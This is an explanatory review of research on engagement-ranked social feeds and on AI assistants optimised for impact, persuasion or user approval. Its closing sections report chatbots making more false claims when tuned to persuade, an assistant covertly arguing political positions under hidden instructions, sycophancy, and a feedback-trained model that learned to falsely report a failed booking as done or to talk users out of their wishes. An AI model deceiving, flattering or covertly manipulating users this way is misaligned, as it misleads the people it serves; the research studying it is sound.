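In late 2017 Facebook's users were liking, commenting and resharing less than before. In just over a month, staff devised a score called "meaningful social interactions", and in early 2018 the company began ranking its News Feed to raise it. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, gives the points for each response:

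| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare with no text added | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment needed at least five different words to count as significant. Staff could then multiply the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

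Suppose friends' responses count in full. If 300 friends like a photo of a new baby, the photo earns 300 points. If 40 strangers each post an insulting comment under a post about a bus lane, and each comment is worth 30 points multiplied by 0.3 because it comes from a stranger, that post earns 40 × 30 × 0.3 = 360 points. A comment's points depend on its length and who wrote it, not on whether it is friendly.

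Facebook had some evidence for its numbers. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Many cared little about having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with enough text still earned the top score. Staff also looked at experiments that gave some posts a few more likes or comments, and used them to predict how many new posts people would write as a result. These experiments measure what keeps people posting, which isn't the same as what they find meaningful.

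Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the public that the new ranking would improve users' well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found another motive in internal memos, the fear that people would eventually stop using Facebook altogether. The new ranking slowed the fall in comments. When a team later proposed removing a boost for posts likely to travel down long chains of reshares, Zuckerberg was unwilling to do it widely if it would lower the new score much. Facebook had already removed the boost for civic and health posts, after tests showed that this reduced false content.

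The weight on the "angry" emoji shows how much room for judgement there was. It started at 5 points like the other reactions, then fell to 1.5 and, in 2020, to zero. According to a planning document that Metz quotes, staff asked the communications team whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

According to an April 2019 internal report by Facebook researchers, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its share of negative posts had risen from half to 80%, and attributed the rise to the new ranking. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties told Facebook that they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

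The parties had an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their own behaviour, and there was no comparison group. A Facebook spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. Still, if the parties were even roughly right, the feed favoured a party that was good at attacks over one that was good at explaining pension policy, so its effect was not neutral even though its aim and procedure were.

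### Switching the ranking off, and on

A lot else happened in politics around 2018, so the Facebook documents can't show how much the weights mattered. Researchers can get better evidence from experiments that randomly assign users to different feeds.

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recount in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) that these users saw a different mix of political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and polarization didn't detectably change.

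In a second Meta experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), researchers kept the ranking but cut what 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. Those users saw more from the other political side and less uncivil language. None of eight attitude measures changed, including affective polarization, which is how much people dislike the other party's supporters compared with their own.

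Both experiments changed the feeds of people who had already spent years with Facebook's algorithm, so they don't establish that ranking has little effect on political opinion. Gauthier and colleagues studied what happens when someone starts using an algorithmic feed.

In 2023 X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. Of the 4,965 Americans who completed the study, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some people therefore switched the algorithm on, others switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they already had. About 85% said they had used their assigned feed most or all of the time.

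The first three columns of figures cover people who started on the chronological feed. The last covers people who started on the algorithm.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Effect of switching on (points) | Effect of switching off (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
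| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome in the table, while switching off had no statistically significant effect on any of them. The Republican issues included inflation, immigration and crime. The estimates are imprecise, and the true effect on priorities could plausibly be anything from 0.7 to 8.7 points. Neither switch changed people's party identification or affective polarization. The shifts in opinion seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

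Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is the accounts people follow. Suppose a woman turns on the algorithm, likes what a conservative activist says about crime, and follows him. If she later goes back to the chronological feed, his posts will still be in it, because that feed shows posts from the accounts she follows.

The data fit this explanation. People who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists, and people who switched it off didn't unfollow them. The researchers also worked out what each person would see in a chronological feed at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had never switched.

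The Meta and X results can both be right, because people who lose an algorithm after years of use still follow the accounts it led them to and still hold the opinions they formed along the way. X users who switched the algorithm off showed no change in their political attitudes, and neither did Meta's users.

The difference may have other causes. People who choose a chronological feed may be unusual. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits but couldn't rule out differences in personality. The platforms also differ. Political information and news made up only a small fraction of what Facebook users saw in 2020, whereas about half the posts in X's algorithmic feed were political. No Meta experiment tested switching the ranking on, so we don't know whether doing so would have changed opinions there.

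The result also doesn't show that X's objective creates an influence incentive. The feed raised engagement and shifted opinions, but the shift in opinions may not have contributed to the engagement.

### Engagement feeds that researchers built themselves

Gauthier and colleagues had to take X's algorithm as they found it, with whatever adjustments the company had made. William Brady and colleagues avoided this by experimenting on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build feeds. They randomly gave 2,000 American partisans one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election (Northwestern University, *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content*). One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and the third, which they called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of extreme users and of people who post constantly.

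Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it. People using it came to think their network was more hostile to the other party. Their posting, liking and sharing didn't significantly change.

They also judged less accurately what others thought of toxic posts, but the university's two accounts differ on the direction of the error. According to Northwestern, users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that users thought their network was less tolerant than it was.

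After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. That counts against the idea that users must want whatever an engagement feed gives them. But Bluesky's users lean left, and people who join a small rival to X may have unusual tastes in feeds.

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested one possible reason an engagement feed might favour heated material even if nobody designed it to. They built a simple news page that showed each visitor ten articles about the same event, two from each of five positions between far left and far right. The visitor clicked on one, then said whether they would like it, share it, do both or do neither. Each visit changed the order of the articles for later visitors.

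In a first study with 432 people, those with extreme views said they would like or share the article they had clicked on about half the time, while moderates did so 30–40% of the time. In the model, a click adds 1 to an article's popularity, and a like or share adds a further *η*. So a reader's average influence on the ranking is

1 + *η* × (chance of liking or sharing)

The table shows how this affects two readers, assuming the extreme reader likes or shares 50% of the time and the moderate reader 35%.

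| Extra weight *η* | Extreme reader's influence | Moderate reader's influence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 16 | 11.5 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 51 | 36 | 1.42 |

If only clicks count, the two readers have equal influence. At a weight of 30, the extreme reader has 39% more influence, and raising the weight to 100 makes little further difference. People also click more on articles near the top. In this study, each place up the list made an article about 9% more likely to get the click, so the first of ten articles had roughly twice the chance of the last. Extreme readers push an article up, other people then click on it because it is high on the list, and those clicks help to keep it there.

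D'Ignazi and colleagues then tested this on 1,534 people. One ranking counted only clicks and was the same for everyone. The other gave likes and shares a weight of 100 and kept separate lists for the left, centre and right. Under the second ranking, left-leaning and right-leaning readers both clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, and these extra clicks mostly replaced clicks on centrist articles. The clicks of readers in the centre didn't change significantly.

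The experiment changed two things at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from rewarding engagement and how much from the separate lists. In the researchers' simulations, the separate lists had the stronger effect. The visitors were also paid, had to click on something, and only said what they would do on a real network. The study measured what people read but didn't test whether it changed their opinions.

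### Ranking against hostility

Other researchers have left most of the platform's ranking in place and moved only certain kinds of post. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to reorder a person's X feed as it loaded, so that the study wouldn't need X's cooperation.

A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts with at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw. In one experiment the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed, and in the other it added some that agreed with the participant's politics. Both experiments had control groups whose feeds kept X's ranking.

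The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. The researchers changed the ranking for the last seven days. Afterwards, participants rated the other party's supporters from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer flagged posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that each shift equals about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization.

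That comparison makes the result sound more certain than it is. In the group whose feelings warmed, the effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and nobody checked whether it lasted beyond the day after the study. The study included only people who used X on a computer and already had a fair amount of politics in their feeds.

Neither change had a significant effect on likes, reshares or time spent. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that a platform could probably reduce hostility without much harm to its business. People whose feeds showed less hostility liked 4.2% of posts, against 5.0% in their control group, and those whose feeds showed more liked 5.5%, against 4.5% in theirs. Differences this size could easily be due to chance in a study this small, but a real fall from 5.0% to 4.2% would matter to a company that depends on engagement.

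In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test. They held a competition for ranking ideas, chose three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied these rankings to Facebook, X and Reddit together. Each of the 9,386 participants got one of the five rankings or kept the platforms' normal ones.

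| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts showing qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
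| Diverse Approval | Replaced civic posts with ones a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news on the user's interests from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, polarization fell very little, by 0.027 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread). On the 100-degree scale, the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Polarization was estimated to fall under each ranking, but the study found no reliable differences between the rankings.

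Part of the narrowing came from people feeling less warmly towards their own side. That may be fine if the aim is social peace, but a campaigner trying to get her own party's supporters to vote could reasonably complain that the feed made her job harder.

Time spent on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12, but on X it rose by 19. The researchers don't know why. The increase casts doubt on the idea that platforms have already found the ranking that holds attention best, since outsiders increased use of X while trying to do something else.

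Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The fall was larger with Add News, at 0.068, and with Challenging Stereotypes, at 0.064. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did best overall because it reduced polarization without a significant fall in reported experience. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that experiences worsened because the team had too little chance to test the rankings on users first, or because news about the other party is "just kind of a downer". A feed designed only to give users a good experience would have avoided Add News, which had the largest estimated effect on polarization.

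The study found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance and found effects on three. The polarization result was significant only at the usual 5% level. It is more believable because Piccardi and colleagues found something similar, but it would be easy to overstate.

The team attributes the drop in polarization in these studies, which Meta's did not find, to a difference in the changes tested. Showing people more from the other side may do little if much of it is insulting, whereas these rankings prioritized material that was less likely to annoy. This explanation seems plausible, but no experiment has yet compared the two approaches on the same platform at the same time.

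Rankings like these also favour some political goals over others. Someone who thinks her party should stop compromising with its opponents might write posts with several of the eight features that Piccardi and colleagues looked for. Their ranking would apply the same test to her posts as to everyone else's, and she would still lose readers. They call their approach bipartisan because the effect didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. This shows that the ranking treats the two parties alike, which is narrower than being neutral between goals.

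### Is a chronological feed neutral?

Several of these studies treat the chronological feed as the natural baseline and describe whatever the algorithm shows more of as "amplified". This baseline has advantages, since anyone can understand the rule and nobody at the company has to choose how much weight to give anger.

But newest-first is still a ranking rule, and it favours people who post often or who posted just before you opened the app. Suppose you follow ten accounts, and one posts 50 times a day while the others post once each. The busy account supplies 50 of your 59 posts, or 85%. If it belongs to a road builder with a press office, and the other nine belong to residents who post in their spare time, you will mostly read about the benefits of the road.

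Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that participants would see in each of X's two feeds, and found that the feeds favour different kinds of account. News outlets supplied 27% of the chronological feed and 11% of the algorithmic one. Entertainment accounts rose from 42% in the chronological feed to 52% in the algorithmic one, and political activists from 22% to 27%. One could read these figures as showing that the algorithm is biased against news, or that chronological order is biased towards organisations that publish all day.

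Past ranking also affects what a chronological feed contains. The conservative activists people followed because of X's algorithm remain in the feed when the algorithm is off. This problem may be deeper on Facebook. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a 2018 presentation in which an employee argued that ranking had changed what friending someone meant. People could add dull acquaintances without seeing much of them, because the algorithm would hide their posts. When ranking is turned off, those posts reappear and use drops immediately, which the employee took as evidence that people like ranked feeds. The drop may partly show that people had built up friend lists that were bearable only with ranking.

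Brady suggests a different baseline, which is what people across the whole network are saying. Kellogg Insight quotes him on the diversified feed as saying "we're not making any claims about what is good or bad". The feed was meant to stop a few extreme users from looking like the majority.

"Representative" can mean several things. If a feed represents posts, someone who writes 50 times a day gets 50 times the space of someone who writes once. It could instead represent people, giving each the same space, or strength of feeling, which might give more to whoever cares most. Brady's team moved from representing posts towards representing people. There is a good democratic case for that, since nobody gets extra votes for talking more. But most causes start with a few people who talk about them constantly, and this feed would make those people harder to hear.

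Whether a feed is neutral in effect therefore depends on the baseline, which could be a newest-first feed, an equal share for every user, or no social network at all. A cause could gain by one comparison and lose by another, so somebody has to choose the baseline, just as somebody has to choose a cap on influence. A chronological feed is a good baseline for measuring change, but a difference from it doesn't prove bias.

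### Is it the objective, or is it X?

The most politically charged finding in these studies is that X's algorithm favours the right. Gauthier and colleagues found this in 2023, and an audit by Morosini, Cen and colleagues found it again in 2024. The audit, reported in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), ran 1,120 X accounts for 24 days from the day of the 2024 election. The language model GPT-4o controlled each account, playing one of 14 fictional Americans, and chose whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Every account used both of X's feeds.

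| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Change in algorithmic feed, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |

The changes of −6.1%, −1.4% and −4.0% could be due to chance. The percentages are relative, so a 23.3% increase raises right-leaning posts from 14.9% of the feed to about 18.4%.

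Using AI agents let the researchers set each account's politics before it saw any posts, whereas real people's current preferences partly reflect what the algorithm showed them earlier. But GPT-4o may not behave much like a person. All the accounts were also new and picked the first accounts they followed from a list that X suggested, so even the chronological feed in this study started from X's recommendations.

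The algorithm showed left-leaning accounts 22% more right-leaning posts but no more left-leaning ones, so it wasn't simply giving people what they agreed with. Gauthier and colleagues say their results depend partly on the preferences of X's owner, Elon Musk, who had endorsed Donald Trump that July. But they also cite an earlier study which found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter, as X was then called, introduced it in 2016, years before Musk bought the company.

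An engagement objective could produce the same pattern without the owner intervening. Left-leaning users might open the replies under a right-wing post to see people argue with it, and a system that treats this as interest will show them more such posts. The large increase in toxic posts for left-leaning accounts fits that explanation, but it also fits others. The audit can't distinguish an engagement effect from a deliberate adjustment, or from the winning side having more to post about that month.

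The evidence that engagement ranking favours heated political content is much better, because it doesn't depend on X. Brady's team built its own engagement feed on a network where the users lean left and no owner influences the ranking, and moral outrage still increased. D'Ignazi and colleagues started with equal numbers of articles from each position, and readers on both sides moved towards their own extreme. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) reports a similar pattern on Twitter, where users felt better about their own political side and worse about the other after reading posts picked by the engagement algorithm than after reading posts from the chronological feed.

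None of these studies gives much reason to expect an engagement feed to help the right everywhere. On a network with different users and disputes, the same objective might help the left, or mainly help whichever party is angrier. Any advantage that engagement ranking gives conservatives is probably specific to the platform X.

None of the experiments measured the effect that worried the Polish parties, either. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the Meta research, which changed only some users' feeds, doesn't show how a ranking changes what people write. A party might rewrite its campaign if the whole country had a new feed, but it won't do so for a few thousand scattered readers. To measure this, a platform would have to randomly assign different rankings to whole countries or regions. Facebook came fairly close in 2018,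 when it used a different mix of interactions and video in 11 countries. But Metz reports that it adopted the mix after finding that the new score was driving away some users in India, and countries chosen for a reason like that can't safely be treated as a random sample.

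## Experiments on assistants optimised for impact, persuasion or approval

None of those rankings was designed to help a user win anything. Unlike a feed, an assistant can recommend a course of action or talk to other people on the user's behalf. Researchers have run experiments on three targets for such an assistant: progress towards the user's goal, changes in other people's minds, and the user's approval.

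### Turning impact into a number

Written as a formula, the impact of a user's action is

impact = expected outcome at date *T* if she acts − expected outcome at date *T* under the alternative

Someone has to specify the outcome, the date and the alternative. The formula also averages over lucky and unlucky results and doesn't account for how an action achieves them. The designer must therefore decide how much risk is acceptable and whether misleading people counts against an action that succeeds.

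Suppose a woman in a small American town wants to stop a new road and has ten free hours. The town will vote on the road in three weeks, at a local election, and the council could withdraw the plan before then. She can knock on the doors of people who agree with her, write to councillors, or post online.

Field experiments give a figure for the first option. *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience* (Mann and Haenschen) reanalysed 240 experiments on getting Americans to vote. In low-profile elections, such as local ones, a conversation at the door raised a person's chance of voting by an average of 4.58 percentage points. Canvassers usually reach 25–30% of the people they try. Assuming she tries 15 people an hour, she makes 150 attempts in ten hours and has about 45 conversations, which produce about 2.1 extra votes (45 × 0.0458).

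The other inputs, including the satisfaction scores, are all assumed. Letters win no votes but add 1 percentage point to the chance that the council withdraws the plan. Ten hours of posting brings out half a voter on average. Each extra vote has a 1-in-1,000 chance of deciding the result.

| Use of ten hours | Extra votes | Added chance of stopping the road | Her satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
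| Canvassing supporters | **2.1** | 0.21 points | 4 |
| Writing to councillors | 0 | **1 point** | 6 |
| Posting online | 0.5 | 0.05 points | **8** |

A user who names one goal, which no designer has judged, will get different advice depending on what the assistant maximises. An assistant that maximises votes will tell her to canvass, one that maximises the chance of policy change will tell her to write letters, and one that maximises satisfaction will tell her to post online.

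Small changes to the inputs also change the advice. If the vote were close enough for each extra vote to have a 1-in-200 chance of deciding it, canvassing would add 1.03 points, slightly more than the letters. If she knocked on doors at random in a town that favours her side 60–40, she would also bring out opponents, and her net gain would fall to about 0.4 votes, slightly less than the assumed gain from posting.

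The date of measurement matters most when the aim is to change minds. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) analysed 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in a general election is zero. Contact many months before an election often had an effect when measured immediately, but the effect faded before election day. An assistant scored on next week's opinions would therefore recommend starting early, while one scored on election results would not. Kalla and Broockman found persuasive effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them, so a vote on a road is one of the more promising cases for persuasion.

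There are exceptions even in general elections. Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state, targeting based on those experiments gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls and intuition. Few campaigns can afford such experiments, so if rival groups use the same tool, the richer ones may benefit more.

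An effect can also shrink depending on the alternative it is compared with. Canvassing adds only 3.05 points per person reached in high-profile elections, and Mann and Haenschen think one reason is that other groups are already knocking on the same doors. If a neighbour would have canvassed the same street anyway, the campaigner's own impact may be close to zero.

Suppose an angry open letter has a 4% chance of shaming the council into withdrawing the plan and a 3% chance of putting off a council that would otherwise have withdrawn it. On average, it raises the chance of withdrawal by 1 percentage point, the same as the polite letters. It is up to her whether to take that risk, but an assistant that ranks options by their averages won't tell her about it.

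Mail that puts social pressure on people to vote raises turnout in low-profile elections by 2.45 percentage points per recipient, against 0.46 for ordinary mail. Sending 150 such letters would gain about 3.7 votes, more than canvassing would. The letters needn't contain anything false, but Mann and Haenschen note concerns about backlash against the sender and about putting people off politics. A rule against lying wouldn't cover such pressure, so the designer also needs a view on whether it is an acceptable means.

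Her three options didn't include mail or text messages. A text from a stranger adds only 0.58 points, but texting would also beat canvassing if she could send more than about 355 texts in ten hours. Dewey's worry about who selects the means applies here before the assistant calculates anything.

### Training a chatbot to persuade

Designers can avoid some of these difficulties by scoring an assistant on how far it changes people's opinions, which they can measure within minutes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a set position on one issue from a politically balanced set of 707. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before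 and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. People could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

Training aimed at persuasion raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. In the most successful method, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes of belief. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the second model selected the one it predicted would persuade most. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, shifted beliefs by about 9 points instead of about 6, roughly as much as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. A group with a modest budget could use the same method.

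The most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence. Models given it moved people by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories was less effective, and appealing to people's moral values did worse than the basic instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Training a model with ten times the computing power would be expected to add 1.59 points.

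The effects also last for a while. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36–42% of the original shift.

Hackenburg and colleagues then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made. A language model with web search did most of the checking, and on a sample its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy generally fell where persuasion rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The combinations of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive shifted opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across all conditions, and 29.7% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

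### Does persuasion need false claims?

The obvious reading is that lies work, but two of the comparisons below don't fit it.

| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| March 2025 GPT-4o in place of August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Further training on the most persuasive earlier conversations (open models) | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
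| Instruction to make facts up (Llama 3.1 405B) | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The last row comes closest to a test. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Across all conditions, false claims had no detectable link with persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

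Persuasion probably depends on the total number of checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and the most persuasive combinations made 22.1 claims per conversation, against an average of 5.6. The error rates imply that those combinations made about 15.5 true claims and 6.6 false ones, compared with an average of 4.7 true and 0.9 false. David Rand, who worked on the study, offers an explanation in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*: a chatbot that has to produce many facts will run out of good ones and start using worse ones.

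So the design doesn't show that persuasion needs inaccuracy, and the limited evidence it offers suggests that persuasion doesn't need it. At 0.30 points per claim, deleting the 6.6 false claims would reduce the chatbot's persuasive effect by roughly 2 points, and it would still be more persuasive than average. This estimate treats a correlation as a cause. The test with fabricated facts was also weak, because it raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A better test would be to remove false claims before anyone reads them and see whether people still change their minds.

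A persuasion score contains no term for accuracy, and in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a system sacrifices whatever its formula leaves out. Here, though, a designer could probably require accuracy without losing most of the persuasion.

### Opinions, votes and signatures

In a related experiment published in *Nature* in December 2025, over 2,300 Americans rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris out of 100 before the 2024 election, then talked for about six minutes with a chatbot arguing for one of them. Science News reports that people who talked to a chatbot for the candidate they opposed moved towards that candidate by about 4 points in one camp and 2.3 in the other. The effect was weaker a month later, and the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the corresponding shifts were around 10 points.

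Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came among 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. That fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that persuasion works better where there is no party label. Rand told the magazine that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made far more inaccurate claims across countries and models. A campaign tool that gave every candidate the same help could therefore leave the right's voters with worse information, though it wouldn't necessarily win the right more votes if false claims add nothing to persuasion.

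Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, they had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation with a persuasive chatbot raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

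The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it came last of eight strategies for getting people to sign, at 16.2 points. A strategy that let the chatbot combine all the others came first, at 23.7. Helping people plan when and how to act also did well, as did asking for small commitments before larger ones. In the first study, the correlation across conditions between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05.

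That correlation covers only fifteen conditions, and the second study had eight, so a moderate link could easily have gone unnoticed. The eight strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures. The better reason to take the difference seriously is that opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already did.

So a tool that maximises agreement will send a campaigner to argue with opponents, while one that maximises signatures will send her back to her friends. Maximising signatures may help a cause with many passive supporters more than one that has yet to win anyone over. The designer could apply either objective to all causes alike without noticing that it may favour some of them.

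### What happens when people use a chatbot for other things

The participants in all these experiments had agreed to a conversation about politics, but a chatbot can also raise political topics unprompted. In May 2025, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball. A company could do something similar more subtly by having its assistant slip arguments into conversations where they seem relevant.

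Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built an assistant that could search the web, read files and talk aloud. They had 3,160 registered voters use it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some voters used a version with secret instructions to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The rest used the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

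| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a hypothetical ballot (points) | 1 | 21 |

After five weeks, only a third of the people assigned to the hidden arguments had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40% never saw a mention, and the assistant raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations.

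Rarity explains only part of the small effect. Adjusting for people who never received the argument raises the estimate to just 0.068, and people whose conversations had more openings for it didn't change their views more. The argument was also thin when made in passing, with sentences naming basic income coming to a median of 54 words per hidden conversation, against 212 per open one.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy from chatbots, and their case is convincing for hidden persuasion of this kind. But they tested only restrained instructions and did not change the model's training. The true effect on attitudes could plausibly be anything from zero to 0.069. People also come to a civic tool to discuss politics, unlike in a chat about holiday plans, so the open conversation is the more relevant comparison if the tool is trying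 to persuade.

The researchers told the assistant to argue against whatever the user thought about basic income. Arguments for basic income were easier to work into other subjects, so opponents had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for supporters. Hidden persuasion moved opponents towards basic income by 0.057 and supporters away from it by 0.022. Open conversation moved opponents towards it by 0.22 and supporters away from it by 0.42. The researchers made these comparisons after seeing the data, so the results need replicating. If they hold up, the same even-handed instruction can favour opposite sides depending on whether the arguing is hidden or open.

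Participants whose assistant hid its arguments rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The researchers also took the opening messages from 437 of these conversations, generated new replies under the instructions for open persuasion, and had a model that predicts users' preferences score both sets of replies. The replies with hidden arguments scored 0.41 standard deviations higher, so training for approval should discourage an assistant from lecturing its users about politics.

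### Training for approval

People like to hear they are right, which is a problem for a system that tries to avoid judging its users by letting their approval decide what counts as a good answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models (2023)* tested several AI assistants trained with human feedback. The assistants wrongly admitted to mistakes when users questioned them, gave biased feedback and repeated users' errors. One likely cause is the training data, in which people comparing two answers tended to favour the one that agreed with them.

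Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, went further and trained Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, directly on users' reactions. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model towards the replies that users liked, collected new conversations and repeated the process. Within a few rounds, the model had learned harmful ways to please users.

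In the political setting, the model inferred a user's opinion from the wording of the question and learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was. A voter asking about a tax rise would get enthusiasm or outrage depending on how she phrased the question. Fisher and colleagues' "reflective neutrality", which means mirroring the user's leaning, would look much like this if a designer used approval ratings to pursue it.

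In another setting, the model had to book travel with a tool that always failed. Users rated it lower when it admitted the failure, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea because of the weather. The second tactic improved the model's score by changing what the user wanted, as happened with the assistant that talked a campaigner out of opposing a road.

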